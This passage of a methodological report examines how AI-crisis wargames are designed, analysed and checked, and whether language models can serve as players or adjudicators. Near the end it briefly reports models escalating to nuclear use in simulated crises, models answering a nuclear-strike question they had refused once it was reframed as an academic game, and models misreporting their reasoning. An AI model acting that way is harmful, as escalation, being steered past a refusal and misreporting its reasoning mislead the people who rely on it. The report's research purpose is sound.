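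The same subtraction removes the effect of an alarming scenario, unless the scenario is so frightening that nearly every group orders a shutdown and the arms can hardly differ. An effect found in one imagined crisis may also be weaker or absent in another. Random assignment shows that the varied feature made the difference, but it doesn't make the crisis realistic. The organisers still choose which feature to vary, how to describe it to players, and what to count as the outcome.

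### Advice for researchers

*Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2021) is a guide to wargaming for political scientists. According to Tecott's review, the guide has five steps. Researchers first decide whether to run an observational game or an experiment, and how many times. They then select players, set the rules (including the number of moves and teams and the form of adjudication), write the scenario, and collect and analyse the data. Most of these choices involve trade-offs. For example, a richer game may engage players more but make it harder to isolate the effect of any one factor. The guide offers no formula for these trade-offs and advises researchers to choose according to their research question.

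Tecott calls the article a major contribution but thinks it says too little about how adjudicators can steer a game. Tecott also worries that players' behaviour may depend on the particular events that lead to the crisis, in which case a lesson from one scenario would not carry over to others.

In the review, Tecott also questions the guide's advice to use wargames to explain behaviour but not to predict it, arguing that an experiment that shows what causes a behaviour should also help predict when it is likely. RAND also disclaims prediction, which is prudent for its current exercises. But a well-designed experiment could justify a modest forecast, for example that officials who do not know who attacked them are more likely to delay.

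Three published experiments avoid the adjudication problem by having no human adjudicator at all. They differ greatly in size.

### Seven teams and a downed aircraft

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether military planners respond less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. The 28 players all had military experience, and half had worked in air defence or drone operations. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned them to seven teams of three to five, each representing a US planning cell. In the scenario, a fictional country had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft, and the teams had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Four teams read that the aircraft was a drone. The other three read an otherwise identical account in which it had a crew of four, all of whom died.

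None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, while all three teams with crewed aircraft did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended a strike anyway, random assignment would put all three in the crewed group only once in 35 times, or about 3%. But the result is fragile, because a strike recommendation from just one drone team would have raised that probability to 4 in 35, or 11%.

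With so few teams, much of the experiment's value is in the players' discussions. Drone teams joked about the loss, and one player asked where to "bury the survivors". They also worried more than Lin-Greenberg had expected about looking weak if they did nothing. The experiment could therefore produce results that contradicted its designer's expectations, which is harder in an exercise where the organisers choose the lessons after play.

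Four Americans died in only one of the two versions, so the teams may have been responding to the deaths rather than the type of aircraft. Lin-Greenberg tested this in a follow-up survey of 158 military officers, which varied whether the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. Even when the pilot survived, officers favoured a stronger response than they did for a drone. The survey could separate the two explanations because it took each officer only a few minutes, whereas more versions of the game would have needed more teams.

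Lin-Greenberg kept experienced players and free discussion, but this limited the sample size. The teams also had no opponent, so they never faced the consequences of a strike.

### The International Crisis Wargame

Schneider's series on cyber vulnerabilities in nuclear command systems was a much larger experiment, with 115 teams. *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) sets out the method, and *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the results. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state whose neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region. In a second, more dangerous scenario, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

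The researchers varied whether a team had a cyber "exploit" that could stop the enemy from launching its nuclear weapons, and whether the team learned that the enemy had such an exploit against it. The combinations made four conditions. The descriptions of the team's exploit and the enemy's used almost the same words, including the same warnings about uncertainty.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21% of teams with only the exploit used them, as did 11% of teams with both the exploit and the vulnerability. No team without an exploit did. These results support Schneider's conclusion that misplaced confidence is the greater danger.

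Twenty teams did not play the second scenario, and 9% of the rest used nuclear weapons, which is only about nine teams. Even so, all of them had an exploit, and if the four conditions were about equal in size, that would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The evidence on nuclear alerts in the first scenario is weaker. About 40% of teams with an exploit put their forces on alert, compared with 28% of teams without one. With about 57 teams in each group, chance alone could easily produce that difference.

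In the second scenario, just over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Schneider and colleagues read this as further evidence of overconfidence, and it may be. It also weakens the comparison between the groups, because many teams without the exploit were acting as if they had it. Any exercise with free-form actions runs this risk, because players can include capabilities the organisers did not give them.

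The organisers still influenced the exercise in other ways. They deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be, so the results describe a worst case. Although the countries were invented, 59% of players thought of a real one. Four of the thirteen sessions listed in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* had only two or three teams, too few to include every condition, so differences between locations could have affected the comparison.

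Although the experiment was large, more than half of its players were senior professionals with at least 15 years' experience. Only 27% had worked in government, and 16% said they had nuclear expertise. The main sacrifice was interaction, since teams had no opponent, nobody adjudicated their plans, and their choices in the first scenario did not affect the second. This made the plans easy to compare but left out most of the consequences that Schneider's own definition of a wargame requires. Players did at least understand the scenario. In an online session, 97.5% of them answered questions about it correctly, compared with 73% of people who read the same material in a survey.

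### SIGNAL

SIGNAL went furthest in removing the organisers from the game. It tested whether "tailored" nuclear weapons, which have limited effects such as a small explosion, make nuclear use more likely. Three players each lead a fictional country and compete for territory and resources over five rounds. Two of the countries have nuclear weapons, which are all high-yield in one arm of the experiment and include tailored weapons in the other.

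Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, explain how they tried to keep their own views out of the results. Fixed rules replaced the white cell, the team that normally judges the outcomes of players' moves. Early tests showed that players behaved differently if an invented country merely looked like a real one, so the designers redrew the map and avoided colouring any country red. They also added no special penalty for using nuclear weapons and left players to create their own norms and threats.

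The online version was simpler and took one hour, compared with four for the board version, so many more people could play. *Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) reports that most of the sessions used for research had paid participants. The designers recruited partly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. But the online game had no facilitator or face-to-face argument, and few of its players were policymakers, so the dispute over unrepresentative players applies here too. Letchford and colleagues also saw a few players ignore the goals and fire nuclear weapons at random.

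In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) analysed 425 games with 1,275 players. The odds of nuclear use were 2% higher with tailored weapons, which was not a statistically significant difference. Leaving out the final round, when players could attack without fear of retaliation, increased the figure to 24%, which was also not significant. Their coefficients imply that players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games both with and without tailored weapons, and that the true effect could be anything from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 9.

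Running a game as an experiment does not make its figures sensible estimates of what real leaders would do. SIGNAL's 73% is probably so high because players gave up little more by using nuclear weapons than conventional ones, and nobody would die. In the second scenario of the International Crisis Wargame, with an invasion under way, 9% of teams used nuclear weapons, but that isn't a sensible estimate either. The comparison between arms can still be sound, since both arms played under the same rules.

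Reddie and Goldblum also gave 208 people a survey based on similar crises. This time, tailored weapons raised the share recommending nuclear use from about a third to more than 60%. The results may have differed from the game's because players in the game had opponents who could retaliate, or because survey respondents with tailored weapons had more nuclear options to choose from. In either case, the format affected the results at least as much as the weapons did.

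An experiment's designers also choose how to summarise it. Goldblum and Reddie wrote in Lawfare that, using the SIGNAL platform, they "found some support" for the theory that low-yield weapons make nuclear use more likely. The statistically significant support came from the survey. In their slides, *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories*, Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta (2023), colleagues on the same project, reported that the game showed no statistically significant difference. Readers can check which summary is closer to the results because the paper gives the numbers for each arm, but the reports on the two AI series cannot offer that check.

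### A design for an AI exercise

The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* argues for experimental wargames on the nuclear dangers of AI, and the method would also suit AI policy exercises. Reinhardt and colleagues see tabletop exercises as an early step, where discussion suggests factors that might matter for later experiments to test. One factor already suggested by Robot Insurgency is whether players know who attacked them.

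An experiment on this question could use 20 groups of ten people. Half the groups would learn in the first briefing that AI agents launched the attack, and the other half would learn only that the attacker was unknown. The outcome should be something the briefing does not already decide, such as whether the group recommends an immediate shutdown of compromised data centres despite the economic damage, rather than whether it asks who launched the attack. Uncertainty might make groups hesitate, or make them act sooner because they fear the worst.

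The organisers could hold ten sessions with 20 people each. At each session they would split the players into two groups by drawing lots, then toss a coin to decide which group gets which briefing. Both briefings would then be tested with the same mix of locations, dates and news events. Two facilitators would work from one script, with the same questions in the same order and written answers to likely queries. They would learn which briefing a group had from hearing the players discuss it, so each facilitator would lead five groups with each briefing. Each group would record its decision on a form after the facilitator had left the room.

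Before the first session, the organisers would publish the scenario, the outcome, the statistical test, and a rule for handling groups that fail to decide. This would prevent them from searching the results for any difference between the arms. If they compared the arms on all 19 items in the Robot Insurgency report's lists, and each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 62%. They could still report unexpected patterns, labelled as ideas for the next experiment.

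Like the drone games, this design has the weakness of changing two things at once. Players learn from the briefing that the attacker has been identified and that it is an AI. To separate the effects, organisers would need a third arm in which China is known to be responsible, and more groups to fill it.

### What 20 groups could detect

With one decision per group, the experiment has 20 observations. A *power calculation* estimates how large a true difference must be for an experiment to have a good chance of finding it. A common approximation is

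smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *n* is the number of groups in each arm and *p* is the average share of groups that order the shutdown. The 2.8 reflects two conventions: a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With ten groups in each arm and *p* at 50%, the answer is about 63 percentage points.

The approximation is slightly optimistic for so few groups. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives these chances of a statistically significant result:

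| True shutdown rates in the two arms | Difference | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 20 points | 5% |
| 30% and 70% | 40 points | 24% |
| 20% and 80% | 60 points | 64% |
| 15% and 85% | 70 points | 83% |

The experiment would therefore miss most differences that policymakers might care about. If knowing the attacker's identity raised the shutdown rate from 40% to 60%, organisers would need about 95 groups in each arm, or 1,900 people, for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Of the main effects in the three published experiments, only the one in the drone games was large enough to detect reliably with 20 groups.

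Finding no difference would be weak evidence that none exists. With ten groups in each arm, if five in each ordered the shutdown, the true rates could still be 40 percentage points apart. Only an observed gap of at least 50 points would be statistically significant, so if the true difference were 20 points, any significant result would overstate it at least two and a half times.

Organisers could detect smaller differences with the same 200 people by using smaller groups or by also asking each player privately for a recommendation. With 40 groups of five, the approximation gives a detectable difference of about 44 points. Lin-Greenberg kept teams small for this reason, although five people are a poor substitute for a meeting of the President's top advisers. With private recommendations, the detectable difference would be about 33 points, after correcting the effective sample size for an assumed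 correlation of 0.2 within groups. But this would measure individual preferences, which may differ from what a group agrees to recommend.

Recruiting enough players for an experiment of this size may be possible, since RAND's analysis of economic disruption alone drew on 26 games. Giving up variety would be harder. RAND spread its first 52 runs over nine scenarios, which helped it collect many different issues. If it had used all 52 for a single comparison, with 26 groups in each arm, it could have reliably detected only differences of about 39 points or more.

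## How can records and outside analysts check the organisers' account?

Few AI exercises will ever have enough groups for a controlled experiment, so readers will mostly keep relying on the organisers' description of what players said and did. Organisers can make that description easier to check by keeping records at each stage and letting other people analyse them. The table lists six safeguards in the order an exercise would use them.

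| Safeguard | Helps with | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Written predictions before play | Built-in results | Selection bias |
| Private questionnaires before and after discussion | Shared authorship; also shows how unusual the players' starting views are | Built-in results |
| Recordings or full transcripts | Shared authorship | Selection bias and built-in results |
| Log of rulings | Shared authorship, and results that adjudication built in | Selection bias |
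| Blind coding by people who did not run the game | Shared authorship | Selection bias and built-in results |
| Release of materials | Built-in results and shared authorship | Selection bias |

None of these brings different people into the room, so organisers need better recruitment as well.

### Predictions before play

Designers who write down the lessons they expect should also give each one a percentage chance, and leave the dated list with someone outside the team before the first run. Without percentages, a designer could list every conceivable topic and never be wrong. For Robot Insurgency, the designers might have put a 95% chance on every group asking who was responsible, and a 20% chance on any group pointing out that the attacker would have compromised telecommunications. Players who raised the telecommunications problem would then have told the designers something they didn't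 expect, while little would be learned from every group asking who was responsible.

Organisers could also give the briefing to ten people who will not play and ask each of them to list the issues and capabilities that matter most. If most of them list a way to shut down selected machines, the organisers could have learned that without running a game. Neither AI series reports such a comparison, although it would be cheap and would show what the discussion adds.

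Downes-Martin and colleagues give another reason to write predictions down. They take three risk factors for scientific fraud from the physicist David Goodstein: researchers believe they already know the answer, are under career pressure, and work in a field where nobody expects individual experiments to be exactly reproducible. The group thinks all three are present in wargaming, but adds that this does not prove anyone is cheating. Written predictions at least record what the organisers thought they knew.

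### What players think in private

Suppose that 4 of 12 players favour shutting down infected data centres when the meeting starts. Two senior players argue for a shutdown, nobody objects, and the group recommends it. If 10 players favoured the shutdown in a private questionnaire at the end, that would mean the arguments had persuaded people. If only 5 did, it would mean that most of the group disagreed and kept quiet. In both cases, the notes would record that participants recommended a shutdown.

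Differences in seniority make silence more likely. The second run of Robot Insurgency put three current or former senior officials in a meeting with four junior analysts. Smith and colleagues report that in two of the four runs, senior officials played posts they had direct experience of. A junior analyst has good reason to defer to someone who has attended real meetings of this kind.

Notes can record the disagreements that players voice, but not the objections they decide not to raise. In two runs, some players thought that civilians might have to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. Smith and colleagues report that the players did not reach a consensus in either run.

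Some people also contribute little in large groups. Downes-Martin and colleagues split their own working group into teams of about eight because, in their experience, members beyond that number do not contribute effectively. Each team silently sorted its ideas into clusters before debating what the clusters meant. RAND's groups have 10 to 16 players and two hours, so a few minutes of private writing may be the only time everyone contributes.

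Both questionnaires should ask the same questions in the same words. Players can use a code number instead of a name and return their answers to someone other than the facilitator, which gives them less reason to please the organisers. But a player who has written down an answer may feel bound to defend it. Organisers could check for this by leaving out the first questionnaire in some groups.

### The survey of Intelligence Rising players

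The Intelligence Rising team has collected answers of this kind. According to *Intelligence Rising*, an undated web page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the team evaluates its exercises with surveys before and after play, observation during the game, and facilitator assessments, and a series of academic publications will follow "shortly". In their preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a forthcoming paper by Mani and others that uses surveys and interviews with players. A web search did not find that paper, which may be unpublished or have appeared under a different title.

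Its results would help check the organisers' impression that the game teaches people more effectively than abstract discussion does, but they would be less useful for judging the game's lessons about AI. The first purpose CSER lists is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams in governments and companies. If players find such AI more plausible after an afternoon of play, the game has achieved that purpose, but this is no evidence that their new view is more accurate. The answers players gave before the game might be more valuable, because readers could compare them with officials' views to see how unusual the players were.

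The evaluation might not be fully independent either. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list Lara Mani, presumably the evaluation's lead author, among the contributors to the online version of the game.

### Transcripts and logs of rulings

A recording lets others check whether players said what a report attributes to them, how many of them said it, and what the report left out. RAND's notetakers listen mainly for issues, capabilities and playbooks. A player's five-minute argument that the scenario could never happen may fit none of these categories, but a transcript would include it.

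Organisers should also record the discussion after the game. An article in War on the Rocks calls this debrief "analytically essential" because a game's value lies partly in how and why players reach their decisions. But it is a group discussion, so players should fill in their private questionnaires first.

Full records used to be more common. *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023) describes the Hoover Institution's aim to create an open archive of wargames. The collection includes parts of the Sigma games, which the US government ran on Vietnam between 1962 and 1967. Schneider, who has been adding games to the archive, told the Hoover Institution that reports from the 1960s drew on verbatim notes, usually taken by a stenographer on the game's control team. Readers can follow individual arguments and see how frustrated players became. Most later records contain only a polished summary of the data,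 so readers cannot see where its conclusions came from.

Schneider thinks the change happened because organisers stopped using stenographers, candid remarks embarrassed the people who had made them, and more reports were written for a sponsor with its own interests. Schneider doesn't think secrecy explains it. The same pressures could affect an AI exercise. For example, a former official who recommended a pre-emptive attack on China in a game may not want a transcript to exist.

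Intelligence Rising may be easier to record than a meeting. The online games ran mainly on Google Slides and Discord, a messaging service, so many of the teams' moves and messages were already in writing. Organisers could keep these with the players' permission. An analyst could then read private messages that the facilitators may have missed because they found it difficult to follow several conversations at once.

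A transcript cannot show why a facilitator ruled as they did. Tecott observes that adjudicators often work "in a black box", under time pressure and with their own teaching and research goals, and sometimes push a game in the direction they want without acknowledging it. A log of rulings and the reasons for them addresses this, but only if facilitators fill it in promptly, since it is easy to think of a good reason afterwards. When a ruling depends on a dice roll, they should write down the odds before rolling.

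### Blind coding and Cohen's kappa

In blind coding, people who took no part in a game sort passages from its records into categories. They do not know what the organisers hope to find or, where it matters, which group or team a passage came from.

The facilitators' impression that players portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States is worth testing. An assistant could replace the countries' names in the game records with "State A" and "State B", remove clues such as mentions of elections, and ask two coders to mark each government decision as careful about safety or not. If the pattern disappeared, the facilitators' expectations had probably affected what they noticed. If it remained, players did portray China that way, although this would not be evidence about China's actual leaders. The test would work best on recordings of future games, because written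 forms exist for only 17 of the 43 past games, and those forms contain the facilitators' own accounts.

Suppose that the two coders mark 100 decisions, with these invented results:

| | Coder B: careful | Coder B: not careful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: careful | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Coder A: not careful | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 decisions, but they would have agreed on many of them by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

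κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of decisions on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each had assigned labels at random at their own overall rate. Coder A marks 30% of decisions as careful and coder B marks 25%, so both would choose "careful" by chance 7.5% of the time (0.30 × 0.25). Both would choose "not careful" 52.5% of the time (0.70 × 0.75). Adding these gives a *p*ₑ of 0.60, and κ is (0.85 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or about 0.63. The coders achieved a little under two-thirds of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. A common convention calls this "substantial", but more than a third of the decisions that at least one coder called careful are still in dispute (15 of 35).

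The correction matters most for rare categories. Suppose each coder calls only 6 of the 100 decisions careful, and they agree on only one of those. They still agree on 90 decisions overall, but κ is only 0.11. Reporting only the 90% figure would make the coding look reliable, even though the coders rarely agreed on which decisions were careful.

Coders can agree with each other and still be using the wrong categories. Suppose their instructions count any decision that slows an AI project as careful. Two coders could apply that rule identically, for a κ of 1, and both would count a team as careful when it slowed down because it had run out of money. RAND's list of capabilities carries a similar risk because it includes needs that players only implied. Two coders might always agree that "we don't know who did this" implies a need for better attribution, but their total would still overstate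 how often players asked for it.

To test the categories themselves, organisers could ask a second pair of coders to draw up their own from the transcripts, without seeing the first set. They could also use the final questionnaire to ask each player which three capabilities they would fund, so that analysts can compare the answers with the list they drew from the notes.

### Analysing games that other people ran

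Outside analysts can use old records to investigate new questions, as well as to check a list of findings. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied declassified records of Cold War wargames in which senior US officials faced a possible nuclear war. Earlier research had cast doubt on whether the American public holds a norm against using nuclear weapons. But the public does not make that decision, as the Belfer Center notes in *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, its summary of a talk by Pauly. Pauly therefore examined whether officials were willing to use the weapons in different scenarios and how they explained their choices.

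The officials held back from using nuclear weapons partly to avoid nuclear retaliation. They also worried about their reputations or thought that conventional weapons would be more effective. These reasons can all lead to the same decision, so Pauly needed records of the players' reasoning, as well as of what each team did, to tell them apart.

The study avoids some of the problems of the AI series. Its players were senior officials, so selection bias is less of a concern, and the organisers had not written their records to support Pauly's argument. Other scholars can also check Pauly's reading against the declassified records. But Pauly could not change the scenarios, which may have made restraint more or less likely. In the guide to wargaming that Tecott reviewed, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider warn that biases in game design, data collection and declassification can affect what researchers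 infer from archived games. For example, if governments are slower to release records of games that went badly, the available records will make officials look more restrained than they were.

Tecott adds that researchers who use archives need to know how the designers balanced teaching against research. This would matter to anyone studying Intelligence Rising through archives, since its designers sped up AI progress in the game partly for the players' benefit.

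Historians can do similar work with RAND's early games. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* used archives and biographical sources to examine how RAND's analysts thought about nuclear war in the 1950s. It appeared about 70 years after some of them had played the games. Nobody could study the AI exercises as closely from their published reports alone.

### What the two series disclose

This checklist compares the Intelligence Rising paper with RAND's Robot Insurgency report:

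| Item | Intelligence Rising | Robot Insurgency |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Word of mouth; lists the date, type of group and location of every game | Order in which the team widened its invitations; types of player in each run |
| Refusals | Not reported | Not reported |
| Changes between runs | Describes the main versions; mentions small changes without listing them | Mentions small changes without listing them |
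| Rulings | Examples and general rules, but no log | No log, though the format needs few rulings |
| Raw notes | Not released | Not released |
| Who turned notes or memories into findings | Three named facilitators, led by a named non-facilitator | RAND analysts who watched the runs, without names or numbers |
| Funding | Disclosed | Disclosed |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list their games in enough detail for a reader to find the mistake in their count of paid games, a small example of how releasing data helps outsiders catch errors. But neither team has released the records an outsider would need to redo the analysis.

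RAND's research integrity policy, as stated in the Robot Insurgency report, commits it to publishing its findings and recommendations and disclosing its funding, but does not mention underlying notes. The report summarises the scenario but does not reproduce the briefings or courses of action that players received. Publishing those would reveal nothing about the players and would let readers see which options the players proposed and which the organisers gave them.

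Schneider's team set a higher standard with the International Crisis Wargame. To publish in academic journals, Schneider had to release the game's design and data so that others could replicate it. Releasing the data was easier because the game's teams produced written plans and survey answers, which are simpler to anonymise than two hours of conversation.

### When officials need confidentiality

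Officials often have good reasons to refuse a recording. RAND invited serving officials from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence community, and some players were military officers. A leaked remark about Taiwan could harm their careers or cause a diplomatic incident. If organisers insist on recording, the most cautious officials may stay away or say less. Recording is a safeguard against shared authorship, but it could make selection bias worse. Organisers should at least report how many people declined for this reason.

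Redacted transcripts can help, but removing names may not be enough to hide who spoke. Labelling speakers by the posts they played, such as Secretary of the Treasury, could identify some of them, because some senior officials in Robot Insurgency played posts close to their own. Numbering the speakers and removing details of their past jobs would be safer. Organisers could also delay publication for several years, or release only the coded data and the anonymous questionnaires. Each step protects players but makes the record harder to interpret, and organisers who do their own redacting could also remove remarks that embarrass them.

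An outside reader with full access could deal with that last problem. The reader would sign a confidentiality agreement, study the recordings and notes, and publish a short statement on whether these records support each finding and whether the report omits anything important. Organisers could ask the reader to remove identifying details but not to change anything else in the statement. The independent review board that Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend could appoint the reader, since they want the board to examine play, data collection and analysis as well as design.

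One outside analyst could listen to recordings of a series like Robot Insurgency in a couple of days, since its four runs lasted about eight hours in total. A series as long as Intelligence Rising, at almost 200 hours, would need sampling. Five games would take about 23 hours, and the analyst should choose them at random, because organisers might otherwise offer the games that best fit their conclusions.

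## Can language models stand in for players or facilitators?

Language models could ease the shortage of player groups that limits experimental wargames. Organisers can have a model play one scenario thousands of times under the same rules without recruiting players.

Organizers can give a language model three jobs, each of which bears on a different bias. As a player, the model replaces the people whose recruitment causes selection bias. As an adjudicator, it makes rulings that someone who helped design the game would otherwise make. As a note-taker or coder, it sorts the record of play, which could reduce the problems of shared authorship. A model that does one of these jobs well may still do the others badly.

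### Experts and models in the same crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested language models as players by running the same wargame with 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and with three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). Each team advised the US President during a standoff near Taiwan between an American carrier group and Chinese militia vessels. In the first move, the team set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, it planned what to do after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. In each simulated game, one model wrote the whole team's discussion and then its choices.

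GPT-3.5's rate of choosing an action did not differ significantly from the experts' rate for 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were no better as substitutes.

The models came closer to the experts on which factors changed choices. China's posture in the second move affected the experts and all three models. The weapon's accuracy affected none of them, and the crew's training affected only GPT-3.5. The models therefore matched the experts in eight of nine comparisons, but in five of those eight the factor affected neither, which is the weak kind of agreement that Guntermann and Lenz warned about when comparing elites with the public.

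Lamparth and colleagues also told the models that every player on a team was a strict pacifist, or that every player was an "aggressive sociopath". Neither description significantly changed the choices. The simulated players rarely disagreed, even when the models were instructed to include a discussion. These models therefore could not have shown organisers how inviting different players would change the results.

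Longer simulated discussions led to more aggressive choices, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts. They also led all three models to choose more actions in total, which took them further from the experts. Lamparth and colleagues chose the discussion length for their main comparison after seeing these results, so some of the agreement between the models and the experts may come from that choice.

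### Do newer models play more like people?

Those three models are now several generations old. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six later models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, with students at US universities in four crisis simulations. Each group of students played a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round from menus of three to six options.

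In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second, they did so between 16% and 33% of the time. Random picks from menus of that size would match between 17% and 33% of the time, so the models' second-round choices were hardly better than guesses. But the study had only about one group of students for each role, so it cannot show how often two groups of students would have agreed. A second group might not have matched the first more than 54% of the time.

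Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) set models an easier task in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*. They tested whether a change in the scenario moves simulated groups in the same direction as human groups, even if the size of the effect is wrong. Using mainly GPT-4o, they repeated three foreign policy experiments that Joshua Kertzer and others had run with people. One experiment describes the same choice about an epidemic in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. The simulated participants either discussed the choice as equals or advised a leader.

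The direction matched in five of six group comparisons. Guessing by coin flip would match at least five about 11% of the time, so this is encouraging but not strong evidence. Versions of the epidemic question are among the best-known experiments in psychology, so GPT-4o may also have learned the result from its training text. Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulations to choose which treatments to test on people. That would suit AI exercises, where organisers may have enough groups for only one comparison.

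### Where the escalation comes from

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another or against copies of themselves. The models chose from a list of options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, according to League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*

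League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected something similar from their own game. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The states avoided war in the first version of the game and in a second, where Red had new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only in a third version, where the designers instructed Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

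Researchers disagree about the cause of such escalation. Payne traces it to the models themselves. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame training text that contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson suspect the goals designers write into the game. They admit that a few runs of each version cannot establish the cause, especially since their game, unlike Payne's, let players write their own moves and, at first, set their own goals. They propose varying both features in a few hundred runs of one scenario, with one fixed version of one model.

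Whatever the cause, the third version shows how easily an instruction can build in a result. A model instructed to play a technology company and win the race will probably race. Wording can even determine whether a model answers. Several of the nine models in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) refused to answer when asked whether they would launch a nuclear strike, but all nine chose a move when the same decision was presented as part of an academic game.

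Whether the players are language models or humans, more runs do not remove a bias that every run shares. League and Dawson compare repeating such runs to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

Models may also repeat material from their training text. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier. No AGI crisis has happened, but the training text may include novels about one, or RAND's reports. If a model playing Robot Insurgency proposed physical off switches, organisers could not easily tell whether it had derived the idea from the scenario or reproduced it from its training text.

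### What individual people bring

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models will ever replace people in open-ended wargames. In Cohen's view, human quirks help a game resemble real decisions, and models lack them. A model does not start with a grudge against the facilitator or a preference for working with certain players. It also draws on far more information than even a well-informed official, and nobody knows how to make it forget things the way people do.

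This argument rests on experience, but Lamparth and colleagues' games support it, at least for older models, because models playing pacifists and sociopaths made the same choices. How strong the argument is depends on the lesson. One player's grudge is an accident that organisers hope to average out by repeating an exercise. A general human tendency, such as junior staff deferring to a former deputy secretary, affects every run, so a simulation that lacks it will be wrong every time.

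Better models may not solve the problem, because a model that plans better than officials do could be a worse guide to what officials would do. In *Shall We Play a Game? Language Models for Open-ended Wargames*, a review of 100 studies of AI in wargames, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems are rapidly approaching human experts in strategic planning and will one day surpass them.

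### Mixing people and models

Organisers can also keep human players and add simulated ones. Snow Globe is a program from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies. The program lets people, models or both handle any stage of a text-based game. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduced it with two simulated games, one of them a tabletop exercise about responding to an AI incident.

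*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that In-Q-Tel and the CIA ran in April 2025 to explore how intelligence officers might work with AI. Six people developed a response to a geopolitical crisis with help from GPT-4o assistants. They chose from six assistant personas, including a pacifist, an aggressor and a tactician.

In an earlier trial, the team used a much smaller model, Mistral 7B, and some players grew frustrated because they expected it to look up current facts. The team tailored an assistant to each player, but the assistants behaved surprisingly alike and often drifted towards diplomacy whatever their persona. Larger models kept to their personas better. In both cases people made the decisions, so these games provide little evidence about whether models can substitute for them.

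Three-quarters of the participants said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Three-quarters of six is not a whole number, so this probably means three of the four who answered the survey. Such suggestions may be welcome in intelligence work, but they would complicate an exercise like RAND's, because the list of capabilities that players wanted would include some of the model's ideas, and groups that consulted the same model would be less independent of one another.

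A model can also play an opponent that no participant knows well. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from an institute at George Mason University, describes a wargame in which people from NATO countries faced an AI-run Russian team. The designers gave the model weights for Russia's strategic priorities, its institutions and its limits on escalation. A similar model of China would not solve Intelligence Rising's problem with Western players in Chinese roles, because the designers would still have to choose the weights. But they could publish those weights for China specialists to criticise, which is harder to do with a player's intuitions.

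### Models as adjudicators

A model that adjudicates needs to be consistent, but it does not need to resemble an official. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested consistency with an exercise about AI agents that had broken into a company's servers. The players followed a script and stated the odds that each action would succeed, and a 20-sided die settled the outcome. Epstein then had models rule again on the same 378 actions and dice rolls from nine games.

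In one case, the player claimed a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. The exercise's rules set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro set the target, it chose 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed. In a live game, the player might learn only that the action had failed. Asking the model for its reasons would help, but League and Dawson warn that models can misreport their reasoning.

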